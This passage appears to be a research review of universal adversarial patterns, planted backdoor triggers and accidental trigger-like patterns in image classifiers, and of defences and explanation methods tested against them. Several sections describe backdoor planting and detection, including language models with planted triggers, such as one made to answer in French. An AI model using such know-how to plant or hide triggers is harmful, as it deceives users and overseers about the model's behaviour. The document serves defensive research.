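Zhao and colleagues then planted small triggers in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and searched for patterns covering 1% of the image, or about 10 pixels. The search recovered the trigger almost exactly, including its position, when the training images were not shifted, cropped or flipped, and less exactly when they were. The recovered pixels were highly predictive on the tampered network, whereas patterns of that size had almost no predictive power on an ordinary one. Patterns from ordinary networks also worked on tampered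 ones, but the recovered triggers did not work on ordinary networks.

Adversarial training led to patterns with simpler, more solid shapes and less background noise. When the network was trained on images that contained only non-robust features, the patterns were mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues judged these differences by eye.

They argue that their search finds what a network has learned well, while universal perturbations exploit regions it has barely learned. One of their own experiments suggests a simpler explanation, that the recognisable shapes depend on restricting the search to the pixels of an unaltered picture. When they let the search change the canvas as well as the mask, the ImageNet patterns lost any recognisable content and gathered in the corners of the picture, yet their predictive power stayed about the same.

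### Where the network looks and what decides

Zhao and colleagues also checked their patterns with Grad-CAM, which produces an attention map showing the image regions that count most towards a class. Grad-CAM takes the grids of responses from a late convolutional layer, weights each grid by how sensitive the class score is to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. When they pasted the pattern for "tench", a fish, into several photographs, the map's bright areas moved from the photographs' own content to the clearest shapes in the pattern.

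They also tried the reverse. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they cut out the 10% of a photograph that Grad-CAM marked as most important and pasted it into photographs of other classes. These cut-outs rarely made the network predict the class they came from, whereas patterns of the same size from the mask search had an average predictive power of 0.94.

Both results can be right, because an attention map shows which regions matter to one prediction, given everything else in the picture. The head of a fish may be decisive in a photograph that also shows water and an angler's hands, but too weak to make the network classify a photograph of a bus as a tench. Zhao and colleagues say the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Grad-CAM explains single images and their search optimises for many. The comparison still shows that finding the regions that matter to a prediction is a different task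 from finding a signal that can control the prediction.

The problem is worse for a faint pattern that covers the whole image, because every region contains both the photograph and the pattern. If the iguana texture is laid over a picture of a cat, a map could correctly mark the cat's face as the most important region without showing whether the fur or the texture produced the answer.

### Trigger-like patterns that nobody planted

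Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found a patch covering 0.9% of the image, about 22 by 22 pixels, that makes an untampered VGG16 assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs to one class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that patterns covering 1% of an image can't do this unless someone has planted a trigger, but their conclusion holds only for their search method. That method had to take its pixels from an existing picture, while Tao, Wang and colleagues could give theirs any colour. This freedom is probably the main reason for the different results, though the networks and classes also differ.

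Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 networks with no known tampering, most of them image classifiers. They found 315 trigger-like patterns, with at least one in every network. In one network that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the prediction on 90% of the test texts. Perhaps only a few of the 315 are dominant patterns, since the count includes patterns that work on a single class and alterations that differ from image to image. Tao and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the architecture and training procedure.

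A US government programme compared such patterns directly with planted ones. From 2020, the intelligence research agency IARPA paid several teams to build detectors that separate tampered networks from clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that in nine of the first 12 test rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were mistaken for tampered ones by at least half of the teams. One suspected reason was that these networks contained accidental triggers.

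To test this, researchers in the programme searched for patches on networks that recognise traffic signs. The most relevant patches covered 5–15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. On tampered networks, some searches rediscovered the planted trigger. When the attacked sign had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time led to the same wrong answer as that trigger. Excluding the rediscovered triggers, clean and tampered networks were about equally easy to attack, and no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The source's sentence on the 80% limit seems to be missing a "not", but the rest of the passage supports this reading.)

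Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that accidental ones did not distort the detectors' scores. The first conclusion is plausible for these networks, although the patch on VGG16 shows that an accidental trigger can exceed 80% elsewhere. The evidence for the second is weak, because only one of the 108 clean networks in that round had fooled half of the teams, and a single case can hardly show whether accidental triggers cause false alarms.

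Planted and accidental patterns probably differ in strength because training rewards a response only to the planted ones. During tampering, the trigger predicts the new label almost perfectly, so the network learns a response specific to it. Ordinary training doesn't reward a response to the iguana texture, so a search has to build such a pattern from sensitivities the network acquired for other reasons.

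Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, show how simple the planted response can be. At each layer, they subtracted the features of clean images from the features of the same images with the trigger, and averaged the differences. This gives one direction per layer. They tested it on 33 vision transformers with planted triggers, in three ways:

| Intervention | What they counted | Before | After |
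| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the direction to clean images' features | Images sent to the trigger's class | not given | 93.7% |
| Subtract it from triggered images' features | Images back in their original class | 2.1% | 53.8% |
| Remove it from the network's weights | Triggered images sent to the trigger's class | 97.7% | 6.7% |

Removing the direction lowered average accuracy on clean images only from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the trigger's effect. Dominant patterns still lack this kind of causal evidence. Researchers could apply the same procedure to the iguana texture by averaging the change the texture makes to VGG19's features, removing that direction and counting the iguana predictions that remain.

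Karayalçin and colleagues also tested whether single-image perturbations use the planted direction. On CIFAR-100, such perturbations of clean images seldom led to the trigger's class, with a rate of about 5% or less for most kinds of trigger. When the trigger was faint, the perturbations that did reach its class moved the middle layers' features partly along the planted direction. When the trigger was a visible patch, they did not, presumably because a faint perturbation can't imitate a patch.

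### Can explanation methods find a planted trigger?

An attribution map scores each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods of making these maps on a ResNet50 and a VGG19, using 100 photographs that contained a planted patch. They measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

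Most of the methods did worse than the edge detector or only slightly better. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes, beat it consistently. Five others beat it modestly on average. Five of these six methods change the input and observe the result. The sixth, saliency, computes how the output would respond to tiny changes in each pixel.

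A correct map can also have a low correlation with the outline of the patch. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth, for example, a correct map marks only the mouth. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, avoid this problem by taking the pixels that a map ranks highest in a triggered image and replacing them with the same pixels from the image before the trigger was added. If those pixels caused the changed prediction, the original prediction should return. Earlier tests blanked out the pixels instead, which produces images unlike anything in the training data, and that alone might change the prediction.

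Yang and colleagues checked both that the score of the trigger's class falls and that the score of the correct class recovers. Without the second check, a map that picks out pixels suited to an adversarial attack could do well by disturbing the trigger's class without restoring the correct one. They compared nine methods and found that ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores can highlight quite different regions from ranking them by the signed scores.

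Attribution maps need an image that already contains the trigger. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network doesn't have one, and would have to generate pictures of whatever drives the network towards a class, which is called feature visualisation or feature synthesis. Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods on 1,000 people. For each of the 12 triggers, participants saw pictures generated by one method, or by all nine together, and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. None of the nine helped people identify the style triggers reliably. Pictures generated to activate the output for the trigger's class helped more than pictures generated to activate individual hidden units that feed into it.

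The test became a public competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One entry beat the previous record of 49%. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, even though these triggers worked on only 17.6% to 40% of photographs. The entries still could not identify triggers based on style.

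Both of those entries compared the tampered network with a clean one. The first listed concepts that affected a class in the tampered network but not in the clean one. The second looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. This comparison isn't possible for a dominant pattern, because VGG19 has no version without the flaw. The same methods would therefore probably explain the iguana texture less well than they explained planted triggers.

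In a user study reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people tried to learn how a classifier makes its decisions. They were worse at predicting its answers when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

Newer tests mostly use language models, where planted triggers are words or phrases. Entrants in a 2023 competition were given target outputs and had to recover the texts planted to trigger them. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the best methods recovered only about 16% of these texts, roughly the same as randomly sampling sentences similar to the known examples. The searches also found other texts that produced the target outputs, and these were hard to tell apart from the planted ones. The same problem arises in image networks, where a search can find an effective pattern other than the planted one.

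*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a counterpart to the shift Zhao and colleagues saw. In certain parts of tampered models, attention moves to the trigger words far more than in clean models. But *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why such signs need a causal test. It studies models with a planted trigger that makes them answer in French, and ranks hidden features by an estimate of how much the output would change without them. In late layers, a feature can rank high because it helps produce French words, even if changing it does not switch the planted behaviour on or off.

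Planted triggers can also test methods that trace a prediction back to the training data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) put a tiny trigger in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and its best method retrieved nearly all of the tampered images responsible for a given prediction. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used a language model whose trigger worked 80.9% of the time. Removing the 10% of training examples that the best method ranked highest cut the success rate to about 5%. The training data is one of the main suspected causes of the recurrence of "brain coral", so a similar test could find the training photographs most responsible for a "brain coral" prediction, retrain the network without them and repeat the search for dominant patterns.

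### When a few images distort the picture of a whole network

Signals can also dominate an analysis without affecting the predictions. The clearest case comes from research that compares the layers of a network. A common measure of their similarity is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers arrange the same images in a similar way. If each layer had only one feature, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two features.

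In very deep or wide networks, long runs of layers appeared nearly identical when compared using CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this to a small number of images. In each of these layers, most of the variation lay along a single direction, and these images had values along it that were orders of magnitude larger than the typical image's. The same images stood out in every layer of the run.

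A made-up example shows why this is enough. Two layers have one feature each, and their values on 100 images are 1 or −1, with no correlation between the layers. CKA is 0. Adding a single image with a value of 50 in both layers raises CKA to 0.92, although the layers are still uncorrelated on the other 100 images.

The extreme images shared simple features. In one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they had blue backgrounds, while in a second copy that differed only in its random starting point, they had white ones. Nguyen and colleagues then made solid-colour images by repeating the top left pixel of an extreme image, and these produced even larger activations than the originals. The first network responded strongly to solid blue and not to solid white, and the second did the opposite.

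When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the apparent similarity between layers vanished in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. Varying the colours of the training images also reduced the effect.

The images with blue backgrounds dominate a summary of the network, and a reader of that summary could easily conclude that dozens of layers are redundant. But the backgrounds are not dominant patterns, because nobody added them to other images and the experiments don't show that they decide the predicted class. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks without the effect and lost no accuracy.

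The check, which takes little computation, is to sort the images by the size of their activations, leave out those with the largest and compute the summary again. It matters more for some measures than for others. Zhang and colleagues computed a separate cosine similarity for each photograph when they followed universal patterns through VGG19, so no photograph could contribute more than 1 to the average. The covariances that Ye, Cheng and Huang used to measure neural collapse have no such limit, so a few photographs with very large features could change them considerably.

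## Experiments that repair the network

Researchers can test an explanation of dominant patterns by repairing the network to remove the suspected cause, such as unusually large features. If the pattern then stops working, the explanation gains support. But the search that finds a pattern fits it to one particular set of weights, so almost any change to the weights could spoil that pattern and leave the network just as easy to override with another. Searching for a new pattern on the repaired network is a stricter test.

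### Clipping long feature vectors

*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies how a small patch can determine a network's prediction for a whole photograph. In many convolutional networks, the last convolutional layer computes a list of features (a feature vector) for each position in a coarse grid over the image, and the network classifies the average of these vectors. A patch affects only a few positions, so the vectors there need very large norms (lengths) to control the prediction.

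Suppose the grid has 49 positions. At 48 of them the vector has length 1 and points towards "dog", and at the patch it has length 60 and points towards "toaster". The total is 48 for "dog" and 60 for "toaster", so the network predicts "toaster".

Yu and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. Let f be the photograph's feature vector at a position and f* the change that the patch causes there. Under idealised assumptions about the directions of these vectors, the patch can succeed only if

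√2 · Σ‖f*‖ > Σ‖f‖

where both sums run over all n positions. If G is the relative strength of the patch's influence at each position, it follows that

(largest ‖f*‖) / (average ‖f‖) > (n / √2) · (largest G) / ΣG

The influence falls off quickly with distance from the patch, so the right-hand side is well above 1. For ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the image, it was 2.2, and the measured ratio exceeded this in 99.2% of the test images. The average ratio also grew with depth, from 1.05 in an early block of layers to 3.39 in the last.

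To repair the network, Yu and colleagues inserted clipping layers at many depths. If a vector is longer than α times the average length in its grid, with α around 1.1, the layer shortens it to that limit and keeps its direction. In the invented example, the average length is 2.2, so the layer cuts the patch's vector from 60 to 2.4, and the network predicts "dog" by a wide margin.

Clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy on images with patches designed to produce "toaster" from 0.3% to 59.6%, but lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 76.1% to 73.3%. Yu and colleagues computed the patches against the network with the clipping layers in place, so this result passes the stricter test. An earlier defence that smooths abrupt changes in the image reached only 1.0% under the same conditions. *PatchGuard* (2020) is based on similar reasoning, but masks the region with the strongest evidence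 for each class instead of shortening the vectors there. It reached 33.8% in Yu and colleagues' tests.

This is good evidence that patches depend on long feature vectors. Yu and colleagues say that the effect exists only for localised perturbations, as their formula shows. If a pattern influences every position equally, the right-hand side drops to 1/√2, or about 0.71, so no vector has to be unusually long. A faint pattern could add a "toaster" vector of length 1.5 at all 49 positions and beat "dog" by 73.5 to 49. All the combined vectors would then be equally long, so the clipping layer would not change them.

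A later comparison in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* supports this. Faint targeted patterns succeeded about 79% of the time without a defence. Their average success rate was still 55.9% with clipping and 62.3% with a successor method that suppresses long vectors more generally. Accuracy on the altered images was about 15% with either method, barely higher than without a defence.

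The account explains visible patches well but faint patterns poorly, at least in its original form. The failure of clipping doesn't rule out large features, because a faint pattern might lengthen the vectors everywhere at once. The layer compares each vector with the average, so it wouldn't detect such a change.

### Democratic Training, step by step

Sun, Sun and Zhao started from their finding that universal patterns usually lower the entropy of deep layers. Their repair, Democratic Training, teaches a network to classify low-entropy images correctly:

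1. Take a small set of clean, labelled images, at most 5% as many as in the training set.
2. Change each image in small steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, usually the last pooling layer, and keep every change within the perturbation limit.
3. Give the altered image the original's correct label.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the errors on both versions, and repeat with new batches.

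For a clean image x, its low-entropy version x′ and the correct class y, the loss in step 4 is

α · L(x′, y) + (1 − α) · L(x, y)

where L is the usual classification loss and α sets the balance between resistance and ordinary accuracy. The procedure never computes a universal pattern and needs no guess about the attacker's target class. It took between 7 and 36 minutes per network on one graphics processor.

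Sun, Sun and Zhao tested each network with patterns for eight target classes, computed before the repair. Each cell with an arrow gives the value before and after:

| Network and data | Targeted success rate | Accuracy with the pattern | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4% → 0.2% | 13.4% → 61.7% | −2 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1% → 7.7% | 6.7% → 43.1% | −4 |
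| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% → 0.4% | 19.5% → 54.9% | −3 |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% → 0.4% | 3.5% → 89.4% | −2 |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% → 1.8% | 5.9% → 71.5% | −1 |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4% → 4.8% | 23.6% → 78.6% | −1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 3.1% | 15.4% → 86.0% | −3 |
| Average | 79.4% → 2.8% | 12.6% → 69.3% | −2 |

VGG19, the network with the iguana texture, is the hardest to repair. After the repair, the patterns rarely produce their target class, but they still cause many other errors. VGG19 classifies about 66% of clean photographs correctly, but only 43.1% when a pattern is added. For untargeted patterns, the repair lowered the average fooling rate over six networks from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the rate on VGG19 only fell from 94.3% to 55.9%.

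The repair also worked on patterns from four other search methods, including visible patches covering 2% of the image. The average success rate of these patches fell from 60.1% to 1.4%. Sun, Sun and Zhao repaired ResNet50 for a perturbation limit of 10 and then tested it with a limit of 15. The success rate was 11.5%, compared with 91.3% before the repair.

One comparison supports the idea that low entropy is the cause. Sun, Sun and Zhao also fine-tuned the networks on ordinary adversarial images, with the same amount of data and the same number of steps per image. Targeted patterns still succeeded 45.5% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Even when the adversarial images were made for the attacker's actual target class, the success rate was 16.7%. Training on low-entropy images evidently helps the network in a way that training on ordinary adversarial images doesn't, at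 least in such a short training run.

After the repair, however, the ResNet50 patterns that keep entropy high succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. The repair therefore also stops patterns that never had the low entropy it trains the network against. It probably makes the network less sensitive to a wider range of changes, not only those that lower entropy.

### What other defences cost

Sun, Sun and Zhao compared Democratic Training with several other defences against targeted patterns:

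| Defence | Targeted success rate | Accuracy with the pattern | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 |
| Fine-tuning on ten known patterns | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| Clipping | 55.9% | 15.0% | −7.3 |

Borkar, Heide and Karam built a defence called selective feature regeneration on their experiment with the first layer's filters. They inserted small trainable units into at most six layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the most vulnerable half of the layer's filters and learns to turn them back into useful features, while the original weights stay fixed. To train the units with less computation, they blended 25 universal patterns into 2,000 synthetic ones.

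In the comparison, this defence almost eliminated the attacker's control but left accuracy below 50%. It did much better in the original tests in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*. There, the defence raised VGG16's accuracy on photographs with a pattern from 24.0% to 65.5%, close to the 68.4% for clean photographs. The test patterns came from the same search method as the training patterns, which probably explains much of the difference.

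TRADES is a form of adversarial training that computes a perturbation for each training image and balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions on perturbed ones. DensePure cleans the input without changing the classifier. It runs a denoising model on each image several times with different random seeds, classifies the results and takes a majority vote. DensePure's success shows that a denoiser can remove much of a pattern's effect from the image, but does little to explain why the classifier was vulnerable. The repeated denoising also slows every prediction.

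The accuracy figures for TRADES and DensePure look too high. The original networks classify a little over 80% of clean images correctly on average, so a loss of 11 or 12 points should leave about 70%, but the table lists more than 80% for images with a pattern added. The averages for these two defences probably leave out some of the harder networks, which makes the comparison with Democratic Training less reliable. The loss of clean accuracy still matters when choosing a defence, since most images a classifier receives have no pattern.

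### Training against a moving pattern

In their original work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the obvious repair, with little success. They computed some universal patterns, added them to the training images and trained the network to ignore them. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) suggests that the network overfits by learning to ignore only those fixed patterns, so a new search finds others.

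Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, let the pattern change along with the network. They formulated training as a game between the weights w and the pattern d:

min over w, max over d within the limit, of the average of L(w, x + d)

For each batch of images, the method first adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on the images with the current pattern added. It then moves the pattern's values in the direction that increases the errors, clips them to the limit and carries the pattern over to the next batch. The network is therefore always trained against a pattern adapted to its latest weights, without a search from scratch for each batch.

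Shafahi and colleagues then computed new patterns against the finished networks, with a limit of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet:

| Network and data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a new pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Single-image adversarial | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% |
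| AlexNet, ImageNet | Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Universal adversarial | 49.5% | 42.0% |

The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Another version updates the weights and the pattern at the same time and adds almost no computation, but AlexNet trained this way had an accuracy of only 28.3% with a new pattern.

Training against universal patterns removed most of the CIFAR-10 network's weakness to them, but did little to protect it from perturbations made for a single image. Those perturbations reduced its accuracy to 17.2%.

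Mummadi and colleagues propose that this happens because training against universal patterns mainly teaches the network to resist added structure. A universal pattern can't erase details whose positions differ from image to image, so it has to add structure of its own. A perturbation made for one image can add details of another class, but it can also erase the image's own details, for example by weakening the edge of a window.

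Shared adversarial training computes one perturbation for each small group of training images. On average, the worst single pattern for all images can do no more damage than the worst perturbations for separate groups, which can do no more than the worst perturbations for individual images. Training on groups therefore guards against universal patterns without preparing the network for the strongest single-image attacks. With groups of 64, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds, the same as standard adversarial training. The older method, which uses a fixed stock of patterns, took 3,118 seconds.

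### Classes that a single pattern leaves alone

A single pattern affects some classes more than others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a universal pattern to CIFAR-10 images and found that ResNet-18's accuracy fell for every class except "bird".

Benz and colleagues say they would expect such an imbalance if universal patterns contain features of one class. If a pattern pushes images towards "bird", it pushes real birds towards their correct class. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 kept a high accuracy under one pattern, and they can't all be its dominant class. Images in some of these classes may contain the strong edges and textures that helped photographs resist patterns in earlier experiments.

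The imbalance weakens universal adversarial training. If the current pattern favours "bird", pictures of birds become easier to classify, and the network doesn't learn from them how to resist a pattern that pushes them towards another class. Benz and colleagues therefore kept a separate pattern for each class during training. The trainer can match patterns to images because the training images are labelled. An attacker would need to know the class of each image to use the patterns as intended.

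On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy with a universal pattern rose from 88.5% with one training pattern to 93.0% with ten, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. The most vulnerable classes, including "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog", improved greatly. On ten classes from ImageNet, a wide ResNet improved from 81.3% to 90.4%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later method that also uses category-specific perturbations and makes training more efficient by running its two optimisation loops in parallel.

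### New patterns for the repaired network

Testing a defence only on old patterns can be misleading. One early defence places a second network in front of the classifier to detect and remove the pattern. In tests by Borkar, Heide and Karam, it restored most of CaffeNet's lost accuracy. But the second network had learned to remove only certain patterns. When the researchers computed a new pattern with access to both networks, the fooling rate was 87%, compared with 90% without a defence.

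Selective feature regeneration did better. After further training on patterns computed against it, the defended CaffeNet was fooled by new patterns on at most 42% of images, even when the search for them made 600 passes through its data. The defended ResNet152 had an accuracy of 73.1% with a new pattern, compared with 27.0% for the undefended network under the same kind of attack.

Sun, Sun and Zhao ran their search again on six of the networks repaired by Democratic Training, with the same settings and target classes:

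| Repaired network | Success of old patterns | Success of new patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 4.8% | 36.9% |

The new patterns succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, about nine times as often as the old ones. Patterns for the original networks succeeded about 80% of the time before the repair, so the repair removes much of the vulnerability, but tests with old patterns make it look far more complete than it is. Sun, Sun and Zhao call the remaining success rate very low, which understates it for VGG19, where a faint pattern can still make the network assign more than a quarter of photographs to one chosen class out of 1,000.

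The repaired network may be more vulnerable than this result suggests, because the target classes were chosen at random. On VGG16, the class found by an untargeted search was also easier to target than ten others, so a pattern aimed at the right class may make the repaired VGG19 assign far more than 28.8% of photographs to it. An untargeted search on the repaired network would show which class it finds and how many photographs the network assigns to that class.

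Attackers can also adapt to the sign that a defence relies on, as in the search for high-entropy patterns. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) describes a defence that assumes the network's predictions on attacked images have low entropy. When the attack was changed to raise entropy as well, it became stronger at first, and weakened only once the entropy goal dominated. The paper studies perturbations made for single images.

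Newer searches may also be harder to defend against. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the network's weights as well as the images during the search. A pattern that works for many nearby sets of weights is less likely to fail after a short round of fine-tuning, so such patterns would be a better test of Democratic Training than the old ones.

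Mummadi and colleagues measured vulnerability by searching for the smallest perturbation limit at which a new pattern causes errors on 75% of images. For a wide ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes, shared adversarial training raised this limit from 8.4 to 25.6 but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 77.6% to 72.7%. A better search might find smaller perturbations that cause as many errors, so both limits could be too high.

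In a test on street scenes, the network labeled every pixel, and the pattern had to make it output the labels of one fixed, unrelated scene. The size limit the pattern needed to do this rose from about 20 to 112 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that size, the pattern shows visible outlines of the target scene and covers much of the real one. The network's error is then no longer puzzling, because people can hardly see the original scene either.

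Mummadi and colleagues' appendix also contains the most direct evidence about dominance. For each network trained on the 200 classes, they computed an untargeted pattern and counted how many images the network put in each class when the pattern was added. The undefended network put nearly all the images in one wrong class. After standard or shared adversarial training, the patterns still caused errors, but the wrong answers were spread over many more classes. They show these counts only as charts and don't report how the networks classify the patterns alone, so the dominance ratios are unknown.
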